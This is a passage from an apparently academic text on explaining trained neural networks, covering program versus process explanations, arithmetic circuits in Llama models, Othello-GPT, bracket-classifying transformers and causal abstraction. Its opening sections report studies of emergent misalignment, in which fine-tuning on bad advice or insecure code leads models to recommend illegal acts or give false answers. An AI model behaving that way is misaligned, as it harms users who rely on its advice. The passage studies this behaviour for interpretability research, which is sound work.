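A program explanation becomes more useful if several features can do the same job. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found evidence that they can. They chose a set of features that controlled misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the model with a penalty for pushing any of them towards misalignment. They had chosen the features using bad financial advice, but blocking them reduced misalignment by an average of 93 per cent across six subjects. Unlike Nadaf's models, these still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on. But the misalignment came back when fine-tuning went on for much longer, and their evidence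 suggests that other features or layers were then producing it.

The property that programs for misalignment might therefore be "the model represents a malicious or mocking character". The toxic persona feature could realise this property in one model, and a sarcasm feature could in another. We can identify such features by the texts that activate them, without looking at the model's misbehaviour, so this explanation is more informative than "it was fragile", which is nearly empty. Unlike a process explanation of one misaligned model, it also gives us a reason to expect that blocking some realisers will leave others available.

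Jackson and Pettit's account fits these results imperfectly. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire could make it give false answers. So the higher-level property may explain why a model behaves badly without explaining which kind of bad behaviour it shows. Most answers in these experiments weren't misaligned either. Even Pettit's looser definition requires the realisers to produce the effect in general, but Nadaf's strongest usable dose produced it less than half the time. It would be more accurate to say that the property programs for a higher chance of misbehaviour.

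### Arithmetic by many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general procedure, like the one children learn for adding any two numbers, or by recalling memorised answers. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, and concluded that the models do neither.

They first used activation patching to copy one component's activity at a time from another sum into a prompt such as "226 − 68 =". They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final position, where multi-layer perceptrons in the second half of the network compute the answer. The components they identified account for 96 per cent of the model's performance on these prompts.

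Nikankin and colleagues then repeated the test on single units. For each operation, such as subtraction, 200 units in each of 16 layers were enough for good performance, which is about 1.5 per cent of the units in those layers. To find out what a unit was doing, they plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. One unit was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other units responded to only one of the two numbers and passed information to later layers. A program that compared the units with a list of simple rules found a match for 91 per cent of them.

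None of these rules can identify the answer to 226 − 68 by itself, but a few of them together can. In this simplified example, each of four rules adds one point to every number that fits it.

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 140 and 165 | Ends in 8 | Even | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 154 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
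| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The right answer, 158, is the only number that fits all four rules. Without the rule about ending in 8, it would tie with every other even number from 150 to 164. Removing the rule about even numbers would make no difference, because any number that ends in 8 is even.

When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the units that followed one rule in the real model, accuracy on the sums to which that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other sums fell less. Silencing units from several rules that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy much more. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 such units per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while silencing the same number of randomly chosen important units reduced it far less.

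The attention heads that carry the numbers to the final position may take part in every sum, which would make them a common causal factor for that stage. But the model has no single rule for working out all the answers.

### Evidence for a shared adding mechanism

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over whether language models do arithmetic by general procedures or by collections of rules. Small networks trained only on clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round to the start, seem to learn a procedure. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such a network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. A single circle also gives high scores to numbers near the right one, so the network does the same calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds.

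In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a shared mechanism in a full-sized language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 units in layer 18 for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

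To test this account, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's activity from the prompt "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they instead copied activity from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114, and never named a month.

The study also gives an example of a feature that looks relevant but doesn't do the adding. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, and moving six places round it would give the answer. But in layer 18, where the model combines the two numbers, Feucht and colleagues couldn't find the circle at the position that produces the answer. The circle reappeared at that position reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had worked out the sum.

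These results are compatible with those of Nikankin and colleagues. The 28 units fall into groups that each track a different aspect of the sum. A group with a period of 10, for example, tracks its last digit, much like the rule about ending in 8. Each group supplies only part of the answer, so the model can use one adding mechanism for months, weekdays and ordinary sums even though that mechanism consists of many partial contributions. Whether we find a common causal factor depends partly on whether we are explaining why the model can add in different formats or why it gets different sums right.

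### What a program explanation adds to the rules

A full process explanation of Llama3-8B's arithmetic would list the units that contributed to each calculation. The explanation would be very long for thousands of calculations, and the list for 226 − 68 would be of little use in explaining 31 + 45. We might hope to describe more briefly, with a program explanation, what all the right answers have in common.

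An obvious candidate, "the active rules together give the right answer the highest score", explains about as little as fragility does. It guarantees a correct answer only because the model's answer is the number with the highest score.

A better candidate is that the active rules are all true of the sum and only one number satisfies them all. In the simplified example, this ensures the right answer whichever rules are active, and we can check it without looking at the output. Unlike the list of units, it also explains why the model can lose one rule and still get the answer right.

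The real model doesn't give every rule one point. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more units had rules that applied to the wrong ones, but those units gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Some units failed to respond to sums that fitted their rule, and others gave the right number too small a boost. A property that ignores the strength of each contribution therefore won't reliably program for the right answer. Including every strength would make the property almost as complicated as the process explanation. So we can use a program explanation to describe in general terms how the rules combine, but we need the process explanation to know which sums the model will get right.

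### What to expect in a new context

If one active feature drives a behaviour, changes should spread across contexts, as they did in the hub network. If many partial rules produce it, the behaviour should have gaps in places that are hard to guess from observing it alone.

| Change | One active feature | Many partial rules |
|---|---|---|
| A new subject or wording | The behaviour appears if the feature is active | Success depends on which rules apply and how strongly |
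| Removing one part | The behaviour weakens in every context | Some inputs fail and others don't |
| Retraining in one context | Other contexts change too | Other contexts may stay the same |

Emergent misalignment mostly fits the middle column. Nadaf's fine-tuned model gave some misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of prompts, but the model trained without the persona directions gave none in any group. Wang and colleagues took a model that training on insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on good health advice, which was unrelated to code. After 35 small steps, only 0.5 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

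Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show that such recoveries can be misleading. In Qwen2.5-14B, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and further bad advice didn't bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could make the model misaligned again. A change that spreads to every context may therefore reflect something as superficial as answer length.

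Misalignment also spreads unevenly. Li, Dai and colleagues used the original model's activity to measure how far each new prompt was from the fine-tuning examples. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, more distant prompts produced less misalignment, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li, Dai and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. But the same persona feature could cause the misalignment in both cases if an instruction activates it for every prompt, while fine-tuning activates it mainly for prompts like the training examples. To predict a model's behaviour in a new context, we need to know both what a feature does and whether the context will activate it.

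A person who can work out 226 − 68 can usually work out 227 − 68, but a model that relies on partial rules may get one right and the other wrong. Even a model with a shared mechanism can be inconsistent if a later step is less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82 per cent of the questions about months correctly when the interval was no more than a year, and most of its mistakes involved going past December. On harder questions, such as "twenty months after October", it often had the right sum, 30, and then converted it to the wrong month. So the model can reuse the same addition across formats, but the conversion to each format has to work separately.

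Features that don't drive a behaviour can still help us predict it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, the properly nested strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and all the others had unequal numbers. A network could therefore classify every string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested. Some networks accepted these strings and others rejected them.

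Networks with attention heads that tracked the nesting on familiar strings usually rejected the new strings, as someone checking the nesting would. But not all of those heads were carrying out such a check. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some had been working against the nesting rule.

A few of the networks followed neither rule on the new strings and instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They couldn't have used this shortcut on the familiar strings, because it would have got half of the unequal ones wrong. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string used in training. If so, a mechanism that had no detectable effect in any familiar context determined the networks' behaviour in a new one.

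## Mechanistic and functional explanations of learned behaviour

A mechanistic explanation describes what each part of a system does and how the parts are organised to produce the system's behaviour. For example, squeezing a bicycle's brake lever pulls a cable, the cable presses two pads against the rim, and friction slows the wheel. A list of the parts wouldn't explain this, because the parts can't slow the wheel unless they are properly connected.

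*Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how Chris Olah and colleagues explained part of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found units that respond to curves and traced their connections back to the input. The circuit, or group of connected units, runs through five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but its organisation is simple. Early units respond to edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves.

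The researchers tested the units on artificial curves to rule out that they only recognised particular curved objects. The units responded whatever the colour and whether or not the shape was filled in. One researcher then built a curve detector by setting the weights by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is good evidence that the organisation the researchers described is enough to detect curves.

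### Three kinds of functional explanation

Functional explanations cite what something does or what it is for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of a biologist who says the kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood. The biologist could be describing one step in how the body keeps its blood healthy, saying what any organ must do to count as a kidney, or explaining why animals have kidneys.

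Functional analysis breaks a capacity down into simpler capacities. The usual source is Cummins (1975), *Functional Analysis*. For example, we might break a model's ability to give opposites down into recognising that the prompt asks for an opposite, finding the right word and putting it into the right language. Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, describes psychologists as explaining human capacities this way, using components defined by the information processing they do. A functional analysis doesn't specify which parts of the brain or network carry out each step. If researchers find those parts and show how they interact, they have a mechanistic explanation too.

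A role explanation cites a single state and its typical causes and effects. For example, we might say that a model is in a state that is caused by requests for opposites and makes later layers favour an opposite. If we know only that the state leads to opposites, the explanation is nearly as empty as saying that a glass broke because it was fragile. It is more informative if we also know what causes the state or what else it affects.

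A selection explanation accounts for a trait by its history. Hearts pump blood because animals whose hearts did so were more likely to survive and reproduce. Similarly, a network may have a component that finds opposites because that component reduced its errors in training. The comparison is loose, since training usually adjusts one network many times instead of choosing among many networks.

Training may also produce components that it didn't select for. In the networks that classified strings of brackets, some attention heads tracked the nesting but worked against the nesting rule on new strings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found these heads more often when training penalised large weights. This penalty tends to remove mechanisms that a network no longer needs, so these heads are probably not left over from earlier in training. The researchers suggest that they are either a side effect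 of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings.

Program explanation overlaps with each of these but differs from them all. Functional analysis explains a lasting ability by dividing it into steps, but a program explanation such as "the load was over 600 kilograms" can explain why an alarm sounded without doing so. Role properties often program for their effects, as fragility does, but a programming property needn't be a role property. For example, we can tell whether at least two hidden units are active without knowing what their activity does.

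Selection explanations, unlike program explanations, depend on a network's history. The hand-built curve detector was never trained, so we can't explain its abilities by what training selected for. But if some property of the original circuit programs for its response to curves, the same property could program for that response in the hand-built circuit.

### The case for mechanistic interpretability

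Mechanistic interpretability is the search for mechanistic explanations of trained networks. Kästner and Crook contrast it with methods that explain one decision at a time, such as highlighting the input features that mattered most to a decision or telling people what they would have had to change to get a different one. They argue that even many such explanations wouldn't tell us how the network works as a whole, so we couldn't use them to predict what it will do in new contexts.

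One example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. When someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show that it affected the decision but not why. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made it possible to predict similar ones. CLIP's behaviour was consistent in a way nobody wanted, since it gave the same answer to a phone and a labelled apple, and a shared feature that was causally active explains why.

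The example supports a weaker conclusion than Kästner and Crook's, because the researchers could explain the mistake by finding the right units, without understanding CLIP as a whole. Kästner and Crook accept that mechanistic research takes a lot of resources, and that simpler methods may be enough when little is at stake.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability:

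1. It is model-level, so it explains the network itself and not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks each word from the network's output scores.
2. It is ontic, which means that it cites things that really exist in the network and not just convenient fictions.
3. It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows the causes step by step from input to output without gaps.
4. It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

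These conditions exclude most program explanations, as well as explanations that cite only a correlation, a general law or a purpose. In the four-unit network, the explanation "at least two hidden units are active" is about the network itself, cites something real and makes testable predictions. But it fails the third condition because it leaves out which units are active and how their activity reaches the output unit. That is no reason to reject the explanation, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that only mechanistic explanations are useful.

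They also distinguish an explanation that predicts a network's outputs from one that describes how the network produces them. Suppose a network turns 4 into 14, 5 into 16 and 6 into 18. It might double the number and then add 6, or it might add 3 and then double. Both procedures give the same output for every number, but given 4, the first computes 8 as its intermediate value and the second computes 7. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts match those in the network.

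Checking the intermediate steps is necessary because explanations that look equally good can conflict. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams that studied the same model and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right.

### Representations and look-up tables

Some critics of language models think that they mostly retrieve and recombine patterns memorised from their training text. On this view, a model is like an enormous look-up table. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that this can't explain all of their behaviour, and that the best alternative is to say that they use representations. He counts an internal state as representing something if it meets four conditions:

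1. The state carries information about the thing.
2. The system can use that information.
3. Using it enables the system to behave robustly, which means that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour.
4. The state plays a causal role in the behaviour.

The last condition excludes by-products, such as the count of shapes that a probe could read from an image model's final layers.

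Yetman thinks representations are useful in explanations because they unify cases that would otherwise seem unrelated. Suppose a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by several routes. We need a different explanation for each route if we describe only the squirrel's nerves and muscles, but we can explain them all together if we say that it represents its goal and where things are.

His main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to continue Othello games from lists of moves, without seeing the rules or the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a version on data that left out a quarter of the ways a game could develop. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal. A look-up table could not have done this, because many of the positions were missing from its training data.

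Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that the model uses information about the board. They changed its activity so that a square it represented as "yours" became "mine", and its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

Yetman's other example is a study in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They then changed which name went with which code but preserved the relations between the colours, so the model was unlikely to have seen the new pairs before. It still scored 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairs at random.

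A model that isn't a look-up table may still not use the representation we have in mind. Yetman imagines a driver who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map, but she could also have tried every road or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. A language model might likewise use a collection of partial rules, as some do in arithmetic. Yetman therefore thinks we need interventions as well as behavioural tests. The Othello study used interventions, so it is stronger evidence than the colour study.

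Even in Othello-GPT, the board representation isn't a causal factor in every legal move. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the model often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board. By then almost every empty square is a legal move, so the model can choose one without computing which player holds each square. An explanation of why it plays legally throughout the game therefore has to include at least one other method.

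### Whether a full mechanism explains the sameness

A complete mechanistic explanation of a model's behaviour might not explain why that behaviour is consistent. Suppose we had a list of every calculation a model performed to answer a question in English, and another list for the same question in French. We could trace how the model reached each answer without seeing why the two answers agree.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a similar problem in *Evaluating Explanations*. They think researchers who study circuits concentrate too much on one circuit at a time and say too little about how circuits relate to each other across contexts. One of the qualities they look for in an explanation $E$ is "co-explanation", which measures how well it connects several observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

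$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \times \dots \times P(x_n \mid E)}.$$

On one explanation, a model's English and French answers both depend on a single mechanism, which has an 80 per cent chance of working. The chance that both answers are right is then 0.8. Multiplying the separate chances gives 0.64, so the score is $\log_2(0.8/0.64)$, about 0.32. On a rival explanation, the answers depend on two independent mechanisms, each with an 80 per cent chance of working. The chance that both answers are right is then 0.64, and the score is 0. The measure correctly gives the higher score to the explanation that connects the two answers.

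However, the measure fails when the mechanism is fully described. If we know every calculation, we can predict each answer with certainty, so all the probabilities are 1 and the score is $\log 1 = 0$ whether the model has one mechanism or two. Complete descriptions of the hub network and the separate network would therefore get the same score, even though only the hub network has a common mechanism.

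Kästner and Crook respond to worries about complexity by pointing out that we needn't explain a network "all the way down" to its individual parameters. Olah and colleagues could describe the curve circuit in a few sentences because they grouped its units by what each one detects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that a mechanistic explanation can use higher-level parts. If we describe the hub network as three inputs that feed one shared component, we can see at once why its answers agree. Causal abstraction is a formal way to check whether such a simplified description is accurate.

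The reply works only if there is a shared component to describe. The separate network has three mechanisms even if we describe them less precisely, so we would still have to explain their agreement by their training or by a shared property that programs for the answer.

### What success in training leaves open

Selection explanations have a further weakness when we use them to predict what a network will do. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can do equally well in training but compute their answers differently, and so may behave differently in new contexts. The training data then "underspecify" the solution, because more than one solution fits them.

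The 270 networks that classified brackets could get every training string right either by counting or by checking the nesting. All of them learned to classify at least 99 per cent of strings of the kind used in training correctly, so "training selected for right answers" is true of them all and can't explain why some accepted "))((" and others rejected it. Other facts about their training and design explain some of the difference. None of the networks with a single layer learned the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, and the one they learned depended partly on their random starting weights.

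More informative training data might not be enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider data for which one solution is the most accurate, while a simpler solution makes slightly larger errors. They use a result from Bayesian statistics, in which the data make some solutions more probable than others. Let $\delta$ be the difference in average error and $\Delta\lambda$ the difference in complexity. If we ignore some smaller terms, the simpler solution is more probable as long as the number of training examples, $n$, satisfies

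$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\delta}.$$

If $\Delta\lambda$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.01, the right-hand side is 200. The simpler solution is then more probable until there are about 1,450 examples, after which the accurate solution becomes more probable.

Ordinary training doesn't work by Bayesian inference, so this shows only what could happen. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention an experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues in which training behaved similarly. The transformers first approached a simple solution and later settled on a more complex one. The simple solution generalised, while the complex one memorised the training examples, so simplicity isn't always a danger.

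### One network explained in five ways

Suppose a network has learned the nesting rule, and we want to explain why it classifies familiar strings correctly. The table compares five explanations and their predictions for the new string "))((". A closing bracket is "early" if it comes before its matching opening bracket.

| Explanation | What it cites | Evidence for it | Prediction after damage to a part | Prediction for "))((" |
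|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Particular heads and units and how they interact | Interventions on those parts | Which strings the network will get wrong | Rejects it, if the parts work as before |
| Functional analysis | The abilities to notice early closing brackets and to compare the totals | Errors that fit the loss of one ability | If it stops noticing early brackets, it will go by the totals | Rejects it |
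| Role | A state that early closing brackets cause and that leads to rejection | Decoding the state and intervening on it | Fewer rejections if the state is missing | Rejects it, if the string causes the state |
| Selection | The errors that training reduced | The training data and the history of the weights | None | None, because counting would have done as well |
| Program | The property that some state or other registers an early closing bracket | Tests of several realisers | No change if another realiser remains | Rejects it, if any realiser is present |

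The functional analysis predicts that some damage will not affect behaviour in familiar contexts. If the network stops detecting early closing brackets but still compares the totals of opening and closing brackets, it will classify every familiar string correctly but wrongly accept "))((".

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found something similar when they made every attention head spread its attention evenly over all the earlier symbols. This reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it often had a large effect on the networks' answers to new strings. The loss of accuracy on familiar strings was only weakly correlated (0.24) with how much the answers to new strings changed.

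The condition in the mechanistic row, that the parts work as before, can also fail. One common type of head attended to different places in a string depending on how the string ended. Given how the new strings ended, these heads should have attended to the places where the nesting was intact, but a quarter of them consistently attended to the places where it was broken. An accurate description of what these heads did with familiar strings would have led to a wrong prediction about new ones.

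Sometimes we can predict a network's behaviour in a new context without knowing the mechanism. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 79 models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move the first "do" or "does" to the front, or to move the one that belongs to the main verb. Both rules gave the same results in training but differed on some new sentences. Models with a head that attended to the main verb's "do" or "does" usually followed the main-verb rule on the new sentences, but disabling those heads barely changed the models' choices. The heads were good evidence of which rule a model had learned, although they seem to have done little to carry it out.

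## Where the line between program and process blurs in distributed systems

In an ordinary computer, a program explanation is fairly easy to tell from a process explanation. When a shop's computer prints a list of customers in alphabetical order, the sorting program, the file of names and the chips are separate. The shop can add a customer without changing the program, or move the program to a new machine. We can therefore say what program the computer was running without saying which electrical states carried it out.

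A trained network does not keep its knowledge separate from its program. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, notes that people usually regard a network's weights as its knowledge, and that the weights also "play the role of the program in a conventional computer". Clark thinks that if the brain is like this, distinguishing processing from data, or an algorithm from its implementation, becomes less useful.

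David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce past tenses because they wanted to explain why young children often say "went" correctly and later start saying "goed". According to Smolensky, the connections that produce "went" are reliable while the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular. As the child learns more regular verbs, strong connections develop that add "-ed", and the old connections can't overcome them without further practice. Because the same weights store all the verbs, adding new ones can change what the network does with those it already had, whereas adding a customer to the shop's file doesn't change how the computer spells the other names.

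Networks usually run on ordinary computers, where the weights are a file and a separate program does the multiplying and adding. That program is the same for every network of a given design, whatever the network has learned, so it can't explain why one network gives opposites and another gives synonyms.

### Marr's levels and Smolensky's approximations

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr proposed that we need to understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level is how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps between them. The implementational level is the physical machinery. When a shopkeeper adds up a bill, for example, the computational level is addition, which gives the amount the customer owes. The algorithm is adding each column and carrying the tens, and the implementation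 is the pencil marks or abacus beads.

Marr's levels fit program explanation well. Many algorithms can add, and many machines can carry out each algorithm, so a property at one level can ensure a result whichever lower-level state produces it. But Marr's middle level contains several levels. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a common method of training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and anyone who uses Adam still has to specify details such as the step size.

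Engineers can design a system so that its algorithmic-level description is exactly true. Smolensky argued that we shouldn't expect this of networks. In his view, a concept such as coffee corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The units follow exact laws, but we generally can't state exact laws in terms of the concepts. A description that uses concepts and rules will therefore be incomplete, informal or only approximately true. He compared this kind of description to classical mechanics, and the description of the units to quantum mechanics.

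Smolensky's example starts from a suggestion by Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of such networks. Pylyshyn proposed finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. The remainder includes features such as hot liquid and a burnt smell, but also brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee would give a different remainder, so the network has no single pattern for coffee, only a family of similar ones. But Smolensky adds that the patterns' shared features are directly responsible for their common effects.

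If Smolensky is right, "the network represents coffee" can program for behaviour only in Pettit's looser sense, which requires only that most realisers produce the effect. He compares his approach to explaining the laws of heat by the motion of molecules, which is close to Jackson and Pettit's example of the flask of boiling water. But exceptions in the flask are rare enough to ignore, while in a network they may be common. For instance, simple rules described most of the important units in Llama3-8B's arithmetic but weren't enough to show which sums the model would get right.

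### The same property one step later

Even in a network small enough to describe exactly, a property can belong to a program explanation at one step and to a process explanation at the next. In the hidden layer of the four-unit network, "at least two hidden units are active" consists of units 1 and 2 being active in context A and units 3 and 4 being active in context B, with no separate state of its own. One step later, the output unit's total input is 2 in both contexts, so a single quantity now seems to drive the output.

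Jackson and Pettit's test can help decide whether this total is a cause or just a way of describing several causes together. One requirement for ruling out a property $F$ is that $F$ could be efficacious only if some other property $G$ was. Let $F$ be the total of 2, and let $G$ be the activity of units 1 and 2. If the total is a separate state of the machine, we could set it to 2 while all the hidden units were off, and the output unit would fire. The total would then be efficacious without $G$, so the test doesn't rule it out. If the total exists only in our formula, we can't set it independently of the units, and it is no more efficacious than the fragility of a glass.

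In most software the total is a separate state, because the computer stores it before comparing it with the threshold of 1.5. But we could also build a machine with six detectors, one for each pair of hidden units, and an output unit that fires whenever any detector is on. For each of the 16 patterns of hidden activity, this machine would give the same output as the software. Contexts A and B would set off different detectors, so their paths would not meet until the output unit.

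When a network gives the same output in two contexts, its causal paths share at least one state, the output itself. A common causal factor is therefore informative only if it comes early enough to explain the output. In the ordinary version of the four-unit network, someone who insists on a common causal factor can cite the total, but this doesn't explain why two contexts with no active hidden unit in common produce the same total. The fact that at least two hidden units are active in each context begins to explain this.

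Jackson and Pettit noted that we can draw their distinction relative to a chosen level. At the level of units, "units 1 and 2 are active" belongs to the process explanation. At the level of the computer's circuits, it is a higher-level property that programs for the output, because many arrangements of voltages could store the same activations. Similarly, the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o belongs to a process explanation at the level of features, but at the level of single units it is a pattern that various combinations of activations could realise.

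The distinction between program and process depends on how we describe the network, but it isn't arbitrary. Once we choose to describe the network at the level of units, it is a fact that 11 patterns of hidden activity make the output unit fire and that all of them have at least two active units. The designers of an ordinary computer decided what the variables at each level are, but nobody did this for a trained network, so researchers have to choose. They can describe the same activity in terms of single units, attention heads or directions across thousands of units.

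### Testing a simpler description

Causal abstraction is a way to check whether a simple model of a network is accurate. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a detailed model, such as the network itself, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be a simpler one. We need a map $\tau$ that translates states of $\mathcal{L}$ into states of $\mathcal{H}$, and a map $\omega$ that translates interventions on $\mathcal{L}$ into interventions on $\mathcal{H}$. In the general definition that Geiger and colleagues use, the maps must satisfy

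$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the detailed model after the intervention, and $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the resulting values of all the variables. So it must make no difference whether we run the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model. In a constructive abstraction, each variable in the simple model also corresponds to its own separate group of variables in the detailed one.

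We can test two simple models of the four-unit network. The counting model has one variable, the number of hidden units that are on, and fires if that number is at least 2. The pairs model has two variables, whether units 1 and 2 are both on and whether units 3 and 4 are both on, and fires if either is true. The counting model describes a property that contexts A and B share, while the pairs model describes two separate mechanisms.

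| Intervention | Hidden units on | Total input | Network | Counting model | Pairs model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, context A | 1, 2 | 2 | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| None, context B | 3, 4 | 2 | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Copy units 3 and 4 from B into A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Copy units 1 and 2 from B into A | None | 0 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Force on units 1 and 3 only | 1, 3 | 2 | Fires | Fires | Silent |

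We can find out which model is right by forcing on units 1 and 3, but not by copying whole pairs between A and B, which is how researchers often test real networks. The counting model matches the network on all 16 patterns and the pairs model on 12, so only the counting model is an abstraction of the network.

When an abstraction is exact, the same fact can serve in both a program explanation and a process explanation. In the detailed model, "at least two hidden units are active" programs for the output, while in the counting model the number of active units is a variable that causes it. An exact abstraction is harder to build on a by-product, such as unit 5, the extra unit with no influence on the output. If the simple model's variable corresponded to unit 5, the model would wrongly predict that forcing unit 5 on makes the output unit fire.

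If we lower the weights from units 1 and 3 to 0.7, the counting model matches 15 of the 16 patterns and the pairs model matches 13. The model "at least two hidden units are active, including unit 2 or unit 4" still matches all 16. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar choice and suggest that the simpler, less accurate model may sometimes explain more. It may predict new behaviour better, and we need it if we want to say that the network makes a mistake by staying off when only units 1 and 3 are active, because the exact model treats that behaviour as correct.

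### What it takes to implement a computation

We can't expect each variable of a simple model to have its own group of units in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow us to redescribe the network's activity first, as long as the new description keeps all the information in the old one. For example, we could replace the activations of two units with their sum and difference. On their account, a network implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the network under some such redescription.

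The main example is a task with two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. A simple circuit solves it in two stages. The variable $B_1$ is 1 if the first pair match and 0 if they don't, and $B_2$ is defined the same way for the second pair. The circuit then answers "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. In a network trained on this task, researchers couldn't find groups of units that corresponded to $B_1$ and $B_2$. But when they rotated the space of activations, so that each new variable was a weighted sum of many units' activations, they found the circuit's structure.

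Other translations are less convincing. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that gives the same answers. Its variable $D_1$ records whether the first pair match, but $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies $D_2$. Nothing uses $D_1$, so it is a by-product. Yet we can translate this circuit into the first one by letting $B_1$ equal $D_1$, and letting $B_2$ be 1 if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise.

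Suppose the first pair match and the second don't. In the odd circuit, $D_1$ is 1, $D_2$ is 0 and the answer is "no". Setting $D_1$ to 0 doesn't change the answer. In the first circuit, $B_1$ is 1 and $B_2$ is 0, so setting $B_1$ to 0 makes them equal and changes the answer to "yes". To get the same result in the odd circuit, the translated intervention has to set $D_1$ to 0 and $D_2$ to 1. Only the change to $D_2$ affects the answer, but the translation makes $D_1$ look like a cause. Makelov and colleagues' example had a similar problem, because copying one direction changed both a by-product and something active.

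Geiger and colleagues accept that the odd circuit implements the first one in a minimal sense, since we can use the translation to work out exactly how to control it. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. This seems reasonable if we only want to control a circuit. If we want to know whether a feature does causal work, however, a method that counts a by-product as a cause gives us the wrong answer.

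### When almost any network runs any algorithm

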